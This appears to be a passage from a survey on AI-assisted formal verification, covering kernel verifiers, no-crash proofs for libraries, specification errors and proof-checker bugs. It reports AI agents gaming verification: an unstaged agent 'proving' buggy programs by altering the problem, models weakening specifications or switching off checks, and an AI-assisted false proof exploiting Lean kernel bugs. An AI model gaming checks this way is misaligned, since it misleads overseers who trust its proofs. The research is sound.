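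*AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) optimizes kernels that exist only as machine code for AMD chips. It uses the original binary, including any bugs, as the specification. An AI agent edits the instructions, and the system runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, some of them recorded from real applications. It accepts the edit if the new version is faster and the outputs agree, with a tolerance for floating-point results. It sped up 29 of the 30 kernels in one set, by 1.35 times on average. The paper's title includes the phrase "functional equivalence verification", but Liu and colleagues state that the evidence is empirical and limited to the inputs and launch settings they tested.

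The four systems therefore give quite different guarantees when they accept a kernel:

| System | Same results as the reference | No data races | Stays within its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARK | Proved, with exact numbers | Proved | Not covered |
| Browne and colleagues | Proved in 32-bit floating point, for a sequential version | Proved | Proved |
| ProofWright | Proved only for some simple kernels | Proved | Proved |
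| AsmEvo | Tested, within a tolerance | No separate check | Tested |

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Kernels are short and have clear specifications, but most software is longer and has no complete specification. Anthropic and the company Theorem therefore used Claude to prove a narrower property of much larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

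The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

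The proofs are far too long for people to review. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours every working day would need about 25 years to finish.

According to OpenNET, the attempt to prove the libraries safe also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude patched bugs it found, so some of the proofs are about the patched code and don't cover copies that lack the patches.

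The guarantee has other limits too:

- It covers the 239 entry points, and a library may contain functions that none of them reaches.
- It assumes that the program runs on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory.
- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most laptops and servers use other kinds.
- Claude could not complete the proofs for some programs, and Anthropic has published their specifications as unproved.

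Because the proofs are about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But compiling the same library for another processor produces different machine code, which needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Leip's team produced a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program, including the standard library code built into it. He notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

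A program can also exit normally with the wrong answer. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such errors as violations of the often unwritten rules for how software should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

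Proving that code gives the right answers requires a specification of what those answers are. Such specifications exist for some software, including code that handles zlib, a standard format for compressed data. OpenNET reports that the project also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a separate effort in which ten AI agents wrote a new zlib implementation and proved it correct in Lean.

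### How often can AI systems prove code correct?

The success rates for kernels come from small sets of programs that the tools were built to handle. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) studied ordinary Python, which has no established proof tool, using 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, most of them under a dozen lines. A language model translated each program and its specification into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then tried to prove the program correct or incorrect.

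A proof can fail even when the program is correct, so Lahiri's system labels a program wrong only if it can prove that the program fails on a particular input. In one of his examples, a program should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. A buggy version adds 1 to the total instead. For [0, 0], it returns 1/2 rather than 1, and Dafny can confirm the difference.

With the best model, the system proved 70% of the correct programs and refuted 46% of the buggy ones. Overall it reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. About ten programs therefore got a wrong verdict backed by a valid proof. Most of these errors came from the model misjudging which inputs the program had to handle.

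Lahiri divides the work into stages and hides the goal from the model while it translates, so that it has less opportunity to change the problem into one it can solve. When he gave an agent the whole task at once, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones, and Dafny had checked every proof. Since the buggy programs violate their specifications, its proofs about them must have been about something else, such as an altered program or a narrower set of inputs.

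By comparison, a model that just gave its opinion of each program was right 72% of the time. The unstaged agent was right half the time, no better than guessing, even though it supplied a machine-checked proof with almost every answer.

### Does a proof make its author irrelevant?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof". He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. His argument about the checker is correct for the steps of the proof, as it was for Trivet, the validator whose proofs a language model writes. People therefore need to know how often the model is wrong only to estimate the cost.

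Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reply in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Both work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. They discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe existing software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a real success at finding bugs, but say it did not establish whether the software is correct, because the model had written both the description and the proofs about it.

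In Lahiri's unstaged agent, the proof checker worked correctly every time, but the agent also controlled the translation, and the checker could not verify that the Dafny program matched the Python one. The kernel researchers disagree about the same issue. Chatterjee and colleagues say that their system, ProofWright, will "never verify a program that is incorrect", because wrong proofs fail. Browne and colleagues object that ProofWright uses a language model to translate each kernel for the proof, so a translation error could lead to a valid proof about the wrong kernel. Their own system and LARK both use fixed translators, which people can inspect once and then reuse.

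Even when the translation is faithful, the reliability of the code's author still matters for any property the theorem doesn't cover. With LARK's certificate, users don't need to trust the model that wrote a kernel to get the mathematics right, but they still rely on that model, or on a separate check such as VerCors, to keep the kernel from overwriting other data. Similarly, with the no-crash proofs, users don't need to trust a library's programmers to prevent crashes at the tested entry points, but they still need to trust them to make its output correct.

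## Checking what the specification says and what it leaves out

With a machine-checked proof, nobody has to read the code to know that it meets its specification, but somebody still has to read the specification. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's mind.

A reader can judge a specification in three steps:

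1. Compare it with what the users want, using concrete inputs and outputs.
2. Try to satisfy it with a useless program, such as one that always gives the same answer.
3. List what a program could do that the specification doesn't mention, and decide which of those things matter.

None of these steps requires looking at the code, so they also work when the code is unreadable or nobody has written it yet.

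### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof that it does.

Someone who notices this might add requirements one at a time. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, every version below except the last still accepts a wrong answer:

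| The output must be | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, using only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The same, using every number from the input | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| In order and a rearrangement of the input | None |

A rearrangement contains each number exactly as often as the input does. The error in the fourth version is the hardest to spot because it matters only when the input contains repeated numbers, so a reviewer who tried 3, 1, 2 would find no problem.

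Most specifications have a precondition, which defines the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for them. The table changes only the postcondition, but a bad precondition can make a proof equally worthless. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models to write verified code, gives the example of adding a precondition that the list has length zero, so that the program has to sort only empty lists.

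Under the thesis, a verified program therefore counts as a success only if the model left the specification unchanged and did not switch off any checks. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a smaller edit of this kind, in which a model that had to prove every element of an array was zero changed the statement to allow ones as well. Conversely, a model writing a specification for existing code can quietly alter the code to fit, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that existing methods do not check for this.

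The last sorting specification still lets people of the same age come out in either order when a list is sorted by age, which some users would consider wrong. It also sets no limit on running time and allows the program to overwrite the original list.

### Which mistakes let a wrong program through?

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four kinds of mistake with a search program. The program takes a sorted list and a number and must return the number's first position, counting from zero, or −1 if the number isn't in the list. One list in the example is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

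| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Every number must be larger than the one before | The proof can succeed but doesn't cover lists with repeats |
| Precondition too loose | The list may be unsorted, such as 3, 2, 3 | Nobody can prove a correct binary search |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer may never be −1 | Nobody can prove a correct program |
| Postcondition too loose | Position 3 is accepted for 20, though the first 20 is at position 1 | A wrong program can have a valid proof |

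The mistakes in the first and last rows are the dangerous ones for someone who relies on the proof, because the proof may still succeed. The other two mainly waste the developers' time, because the proof fails and they have to find out why.

A postcondition is often too loose because it works in only one direction. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a list is sorted except that some numbers have been moved from one end to the other, as in 3, 4, 1, 2. An AI-written specification required only that the list have this property if the function returned true, so a function that always returns false satisfies it. The specification should also have required the function to return true whenever the list has the property.

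Lahiri describes the same mistake in a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

### How often are AI-written specifications wrong?

Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right. Two other leading commercial models got 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open models got between 21.5% and 25.5%. The tests included inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs.

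Many of the faulty specifications accepted invalid inputs or wrong answers. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58% if the tests had checked only that specifications accepted valid inputs and correct answers. Difficulty alone doesn't explain its failures. When the researchers had it write Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified incorrectly, it solved 153 of them.

Newer models have since overtaken these, so the best current systems probably fail less often. More recent work also suggests that an error rate alone can be misleading. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models to write specifications. Experts then reviewed 100 specifications that had passed tests and AI judges, and found ten of them wrong. All ten had the less dangerous kind of mistake, in which the precondition lacked a constraint on the input but the postcondition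 was correct for every input the program had to handle.

Asking a model to write a specification after it has seen the code is riskier, because the model may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their written requirements, without mentioning the faults. Each model's specifications matched the requirements for only about a quarter of the programs.

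Across the three models, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass. Of these, 111 reproduced the bug and 74 were too weak to expose it. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse. Having the models study the requirements before they saw the code raised the number of successes only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Several rounds of revision raised it to 799.

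People make these mistakes too. Feng and colleagues found flaws in 16 of the 189 reference specifications in one published benchmark and in 18 of the 161 problems in another. Their own AI system departed from the intended meaning in only 5 of 188 cases. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) examined 50 programs with expert-written specifications, of which an earlier review had rejected 10%. An automatic check found nine more with an ambiguous specification or faulty code.

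Translating a specification from one formal language to another can also introduce errors. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) inspected a sample of programs that AI systems had successfully verified. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones. The models had still met these specifications, giving correct but trivial solutions to the weak ones.

### Which checks find the errors?

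A proof is a poor check of whether the specification is right. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made several attempts at a postcondition for the same program, producing a weak one, an overly strong one and a correct one. The verifier accepted the program each time, but tests with known answers exposed the two bad postconditions.

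Asking an AI system to judge the specification helps, but the system misses many errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong.

Random testing takes little compute and finds different errors from other checks. For each example with a known answer, Feng and colleagues check that the specification allows the input and accepts the answer. They then change the answer slightly, for instance by adding to a number or deleting a list element, and check that the specification rejects the changed answer. This works only if the task has a single correct answer. The method found 13 problems in one benchmark in nine minutes on a laptop, whereas comparing specifications with an AI prover took about eight hours. But it caught only two of the seven errors that an AI judge had missed in their own system's specifications.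 Some of the other five affected only edge cases that the examples did not cover.

Another test changes the program instead of the answer. *P³* (2026) alters a working program so that it behaves differently and measures how many altered versions the specification rejects. An AI reviewer also looks for specifications that Lean can prove with its simplest commands, since such specifications probably require very little of the program.

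Wang, Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people still need to read specifications. They had 300 specifications, most of them in two forms, one easier to read and one that a computer could run. They tried to prove that the two forms agreed, and separately had a person familiar with Lean compare the specifications with the original problem descriptions.

| How they found the error | Number of specifications |
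|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

For the nine errors that only the reviewer found, Lean had already accepted a valid proof that the two forms agreed, but both forms contained the same misunderstanding.

One of the two errors the reviewer missed was in a formula of the form "i < n → A ↔ B". It reads as if A and B must agree whenever i is less than n, but Lean groups it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", which in this case ruled out every possible answer. A person is likely to read the formula as intended, but a proof attempt uses Lean's grouping. The reviewer still found 12 of the 14 errors, compared with 5 for the proof attempts, though this was one person reading specifications for short puzzles.

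If a request is ambiguous, the best remedy is to ask the user about examples. "Remove duplicates" could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. Users can answer these questions without knowing formal notation. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

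### Testing the rules that define C

Specifications for real systems can be much longer than these examples. In 2015 Leroy estimated that CompCert's formal rules for C were about 2,500 lines long, plus about 5,000 lines of supporting theory on subjects such as machine integers and memory. An expert can read that much, but probably won't notice every mistake. An error in the rules would matter because CompCert's theorem guarantees only that the compiled program behaves as the rules allow.

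The rules are written for proofs, so a computer cannot run them directly. CompCert therefore includes an interpreter that runs C programs one step at a time. For each state, it calculates every possible next step, and a machine-checked proof shows that these are exactly the steps the rules allow. If the interpreter gives a wrong result for a C program, the rules must contain an error.

The interpreter also helps with C's ambiguous cases. For the earlier program that prints "f" and "g", it can explore both orders and show that C allows either. When a program writes past the end of an array, the interpreter stops and reports undefined behaviour, while a compiled program might keep running without reporting an error. Developers can compare these results with the C standard or with other compilers. Campbell built a similar interpreter for this purpose in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert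 C* (2012).

The studies of AI-written specifications use the same idea on a smaller scale. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tried to prove that the readable and runnable forms agreed for all 3,037 of their problems, and found errors in 31 problems that had passed both the tests and the AI judges. Agarwal and colleagues also run specifications as programs, but leave out the proof because they need the runnable form only for testing.

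Running an interpreter cannot establish whether the rules match the C standard, because the standard is written in English. Tests can reveal mismatches only for the programs someone tries.

### A compiler that leaves a secret key in memory

Even a correct specification may leave out something that its users care about. Suppose a program loads a secret key, uses it to sign a message, and then overwrites the key with zeros so that nobody can steal it later:

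```
void sign_message(void) {
    char key[32];
    load_key(key);
    sign(key);
    memset(key, 0, 32);
}
```

The variable `key` no longer exists after the function returns, so nothing reads the zeros. Optimizers delete such unused writes, as *Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (2019) explains. The program then runs slightly faster and gives the same results, but the key stays in memory until other data overwrites it. Another bug might expose it in the meantime.

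A compiler that deletes a write meant to erase a key is still correct by the usual definition. Monniaux (2023), in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler*, explains that CompCert does not have to preserve the values in ordinary memory. A proof of semantic preservation therefore gives no assurance that the key is gone from memory.

D'Silva, Payer and Song named this problem in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015). They showed that several standard optimizations with formal correctness proofs could undo security measures in the source code. They explained that the proofs describe the state of the program but not the state of the machine running it.

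Programmers can use tricks to prevent the deletion, but these are not fully reliable. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) adds an artificial read after the zeros, in a form the optimizer cannot analyze, so the optimizer has to keep the zeros. This worked for RSA encryption and decryption in a widely used library. It resembles the annotations that CompCert preserves for timing analysis, since both make the compiler treat an internal value as observable.

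*Binsec/Rel* (2022) instead checks the finished machine code for leftover secrets. It found that turning off the optimization that deletes unused writes does not always help. One popular technique, calling the erasing function in a way the compiler cannot predict, could even create new leaks, because the compiler sometimes copied values from registers to memory to free up registers.

### Proving that a compiler preserves security

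Secrets can also leak through the time a program takes. Suppose a program compares a guessed PIN with the real one and stops at the first wrong digit. If the PIN is 1299 and the guess is 1234, it stops at the third digit. An attacker who measures the delay learns that the first two digits are right. To prevent this, a programmer can have the program compare all four digits every time. An optimizer might then restore the early stop, since the final answer is the same.

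Ordinary refinement cannot express this requirement, because it compares one run of the source program with one run of the compiled program. Detecting a timing leak requires comparing two runs with different secrets. Cryptographers use a rule called constant time, which requires two runs that differ only in their secrets to take the same branches and access the same memory addresses.

In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved that if a source program is constant-time, a slightly modified version of CompCert compiles it to a constant-time program. They removed some possible sources of leaks from the compiler and extended the rules for its languages to record branches and memory addresses. They also reused much of CompCert's original correctness proof. The new proof does not cover erasing keys.

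*Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) applies translation validation to security. The compiler produces evidence that a particular optimization preserved a stated security property, and an independent program checks the evidence.

A proof can also cover a security feature without showing that the feature works. Monniaux added stack canaries to CompCert. A canary is a secret value placed in memory near a function's return address. When the function ends, the program checks the canary and stops if a write past the end of an array has changed it. In his example, a program writes 12 values to an array with room for 10. This makes the program jump to a function that an attacker chose, but with the canary it stops with an error message instead.

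The machine-checked proof shows that adding canaries does not change what a well-defined program does, but it cannot show that canaries stop attacks. These attacks write past the end of an array, which is undefined behaviour, and the theorem does not restrict what a program does after that. A canary that never detected an attack would satisfy the same theorem. The evidence that canaries work comes from knowing how such attacks overwrite memory and from testing canaries against them.

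A certifier who has a proof of correct results may therefore need other evidence for several properties:

| Property | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Finishes in time | Analysis of the finished machine code |
| Stays within its energy budget | Measurements on the actual device |
| Leaves no secrets in memory | Examination of the machine code |
| Does not reveal secrets through timing | A constant-time proof |
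| Does not change unrelated data | A specification that lists what may change |

Even a constant-time proof does not rule out every leak. Some processors take longer to divide certain numbers, and an attacker may be able to measure power use as well as time.

### Demanding that unrequired parts do no harm

Aviation specialists have tried to state such demands more directly. A group including the FAA, NASA and industry experts developed the Overarching Properties, which describe what a developer must show without prescribing a long list of activities. Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), a NASA report, explains the three properties:

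| Property | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The written definition of the system's behaviour fully and correctly captures what people want |
| Correctness | The system behaves as defined under the operating conditions that people can foresee |
| Innocuity | Parts that the definition does not require have no unacceptable effects |

A formal proof mainly supports correctness. Reviewing and testing the specification supports intent. Innocuity concerns whatever the specification leaves out.

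Under DO-178C, developers trace code to requirements and normally remove any that has no matching requirement. Innocuity allows such code to stay if the developer can show that it does no unacceptable harm. That could make it easier to reuse a large library or to accept AI-written code with features nobody asked for.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how a part that isn't required can do harm. The rocket's guidance software included a routine that aligned the navigation system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This was useful on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for a 16-bit integer, and both navigation computers shut down. The rocket went off course and broke up.

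### Can a proof establish innocuity without tracing?

Suppose an AI system writes the sorting program and also adds a branch that nobody requested, which runs only when the list contains the number 4,711. Someone tracing the code might find the branch and ask what it is for. A proof can instead rule out most of the harm it could do, provided the specification requires that the program

- return a sorted rearrangement of the input;
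- change no memory except the output list;
- call no other software;
- always finish.

If the proof succeeds, the branch cannot make the output wrong, alter another variable or send the list to anyone, whether or not anyone knows the branch exists.

Formal languages can express limits on what a program may change. In one example from Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 included the line `assigns \nothing`, which forbids a C function from changing any memory outside itself. The certificates from LARK, the GPU kernel verifier, contain no comparable limit.

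The branch could still take extra time, use more energy or leave a copy of the list in memory the program no longer uses. Someone measuring the delay might learn whether the list contained 4,711. The specification could forbid these effects if the formal model included them, but someone would have to think of them first.

Preconditions leave another gap. If the specification covers only lists with fewer than 1,000 numbers, the program may do anything with a longer one. Developers must then prove that no longer list can reach the program, or specify what should happen if one does. The Ariane software had a similar weakness. Its developers left the number conversion unprotected because they expected the value to stay within limits, which was true for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's.

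People also have to decide which effects are unacceptable. A one-second delay is usually harmless in a payroll program but could be disastrous in flight control software. Once they have decided, a proof can show without tracing that the code is harmless with respect to every effect that the specification limits and the formal model represents. For other effects, tracing has an advantage because it starts from the code. A reviewer who finds a branch that tests for 4,711 has a reason to question it, even if they had not thought of timing leaks.

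## Listing and testing what the proof itself relies on

Even a perfect specification is no help if the proof checker accepts a false proof, or if an unproved tool alters the code after the proof is finished. The trusted base of a verified artifact is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, and that the proof does not itself establish. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's work on computer security in 1981 and divides the trusted base into three groups:

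- formal models, such as the description of a processor;
- parts of the system that have no model, such as a linker or an operating system;
- the tools that check the proofs.

Researchers have found bugs in all three.

### When a proof checker accepts a false proof

Proof assistants are large programs, but in Rocq and Lean only a small part, the kernel, is supposed to matter for correctness. The rest of the software can look for a proof by any method, and the kernel then checks the result. A bug in the kernel may allow someone to prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including "this program is correct".

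Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that one critical bug is found in Rocq per year on average. One such bug made it possible to prove a contradiction using a data type with more than 255 alternatives. Monniaux and Boulmé still think it very unlikely that CompCert's proof depends on a bug like this, because its developers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, fail to notice, and end up with an optimization that goes wrong too rarely for tests to catch.

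That argument assumes that whoever writes the proof is honest. An AI agent rewarded for success may seek a passing verdict without a valid proof, so obscure kernel bugs matter more when agents write the proofs.

Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs in one week of July 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) credit the first discovery to Patrick Hulin, who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect people who followed Lean's advice to check untrusted proofs with a separate tool called comparator, but the second bug did. Ramana Kumar exposed the second bug by publishing an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too.

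Nanoda did not have the same bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar's demonstration also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger two different bugs, but it protects less well against a proof built to exploit bugs in both checkers. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, according to the text skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

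Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as checked. The kernel was sound, and the fault was in a low-level routine for handling text.

A developer can also introduce a contradiction by adding an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Suppose an axiom should state that some outside program supplies a natural number below 10, but the developer types "below 0". No such number exists, so the axiom makes every statement provable. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend proving separately that at least one suitable number exists, which would expose the typo.

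### Between the proved model and the running program

CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq. Before this code runs, a program called an extractor translates it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable. The proof does not cover the translation or the OCaml compilation.

The two languages also treat functions differently. In Rocq, as in mathematics, a function always gives the same result for the same input, so f(0) = f(0) is a theorem. An OCaml function can keep a counter and return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. If a developer connects such a function to the proof, the running program will contradict that theorem. CompCert calls outside OCaml functions, for instance to choose registers, but Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs from this or from the extractor.

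They did find bugs elsewhere, some of them in a fork of CompCert for another processor:

| Unproved part | Example of a bug |
|---|---|
| Reading the C source | The compiler measured the wrong one of two arrays with the same name, and reserved 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Expanding a memory-copy command | On four processor families, a faulty test for overlapping registers could lead to wrong code without any warning |
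| Printing the instructions | The fork printed "and" where the program needed "nand", which gives the opposite result |
| Modelling the processor | The fork assumed that some invalid memory reads return 0, but the real processor could return other data |

Some mistakes had done no harm yet. Certain commands overwrote a register that the formal rules listed as unchanged, but CompCert happened not to keep anything important there. If someone had added an optimization that did, the compiler would have produced wrong programs even though every proof succeeded.

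CompCert's rules also assume that a request for more memory always succeeds. A proved optimization could therefore delete a program's check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

What the proof covers is partly a matter of convention. CompCert's developers trust the processor's division instruction if there is one, or a library routine if that does the division instead. They have to prove that the result is right only if CompCert itself breaks the division into simpler instructions.

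None of the bugs was in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly code. Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic testing of every instruction would address these. They found no bugs in the axioms or the extractor, though they observe that academic researchers often concentrate on eliminating both.

Users can also keep the trusted base small by avoiding unproved features. Framatome's reactor protection software, for example, uses none of CompCert's unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

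Sometimes the verified program and the running program come from different compilers. CopilotVerifier, which checks C code generated by another program, verifies the LLVM intermediate code that the Clang compiler produces from the C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) warns that another compiler, or Clang with different options, could give the C program a different meaning, and it leaves users to make sure that this doesn't happen.

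Joining two proofs can also leave a gap. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the seL4 kernel, on why his team did not simply compile the kernel with CompCert. The two projects use different logics, and he could not be certain that they make the same assumptions about C.

### Random programs for eleven C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares checksums of the program's variables. If one compiler's result differs from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug.

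This works only if each program has a single correct result. Csmith must therefore avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and not depend on any of 52 choices that the C standard leaves to the compiler.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. These totals don't show which compiler was worse, because the team concentrated on projects that fixed bugs quickly. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Switching off optimization, as Airbus and MTU did, doesn't prevent every mistranslation, since 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even then.

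CompCert had bugs too. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false, apparently because it converted −1 to a very large unsigned number. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end, and CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover such conversions.

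In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the processor left out the size limit, so the proof could not rule out the error. The assembler rejected the instruction.

Csmith's tests found bugs in the other compilers' optimizations but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no program that CompCert's development version compiled incorrectly. This result applies only to the kinds of program that Csmith could generate, which had no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, for example.

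### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Distributed systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, which have to agree even when messages go missing or a server crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

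| Location | Bugs | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could cause the tools to report incorrect programs as verified |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crashed, lost data or gave wrong answers |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can deliver the same message twice. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data but deleted the previous snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so if the server crashed in between, the data was lost.

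Another crash occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a proved function. When a server returned after missing more than 500,000 requests, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

The study covered only three prototypes, and it may undercount bugs in operating systems and other parts it didn't examine closely. But Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs and found none, while mature systems without proofs have many. The connecting code was typically a few hundred lines. The tests they built to check the limits of what the proofs cover detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

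AI-written software can fail in the same places. kirancodes.me describes random testing of a verified zlib implementation that ten agents wrote in Lean. The tests found one bug in an unproved archive reader and another in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a file's stated data size was enormous, the runtime's memory calculation overflowed, much as in the averaging example, so it reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them.

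### Why solvers need certificates

Like Alive2, many program verifiers use a solver to search for counterexamples. Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, accepts a program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no counterexample exists. Anyone can test a counterexample by trying it out, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no evidence to inspect.

A certificate gives the reasons for such an answer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, by Tobias Philipp, illustrates this with four statements that cannot all be true:

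1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first is that x must be true, because if it were false, statement 1 would require y to be true and statement 2 would require y to be false. The second is a contradiction, because once x is true, statements 3 and 4 require opposite values of y. The certificate names the statements to use at each step, so the checker never has to search for them and can be small enough to prove correct.

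Widely used solvers and unproved checkers do make mistakes. Philipp's project found defects in three checkers and five solvers:

| Tool | Kind | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| drat-trim | Checker | Reads −010 as −8, because it treats a leading zero as a sign of base 8 |
| lrat-check | Checker | Can accept a final step without valid reasons |
| lrat-trim | Checker | Draws a conclusion from a statement that is always true |
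| z3 | Solver | Reports that a problem about finite sets has no solution when it has one |
| clasp | Solver | Misses valid solutions, and sometimes calls a worse solution the best |
| Boolector and Bitwuzla | Solvers | Misread which variable a repeated name refers to |
| Sundance | Solver | Uses assumptions that the problem has already withdrawn |

Sundance's mistake is the hardest to catch with a certificate. In the example, a problem assumes that x = 1, withdraws that assumption and then assumes that x = 2. Sundance combined the two assumptions and proved a contradiction. A verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid but was for a different problem. The checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

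Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both defects in clasp, and z3's maintainers had fixed two of the three in z3.

### A project that lists everything it still trusts

Philipp found these defects while building what he calls a verification farm. AI agents write all its code and proofs, and no person reviews either. The work goes through five stages:

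1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle. A person checks that it expresses the intent, and other agents look for counterexamples.
2. The specification is then frozen, and the software environment refuses changes from the agents who implement it.
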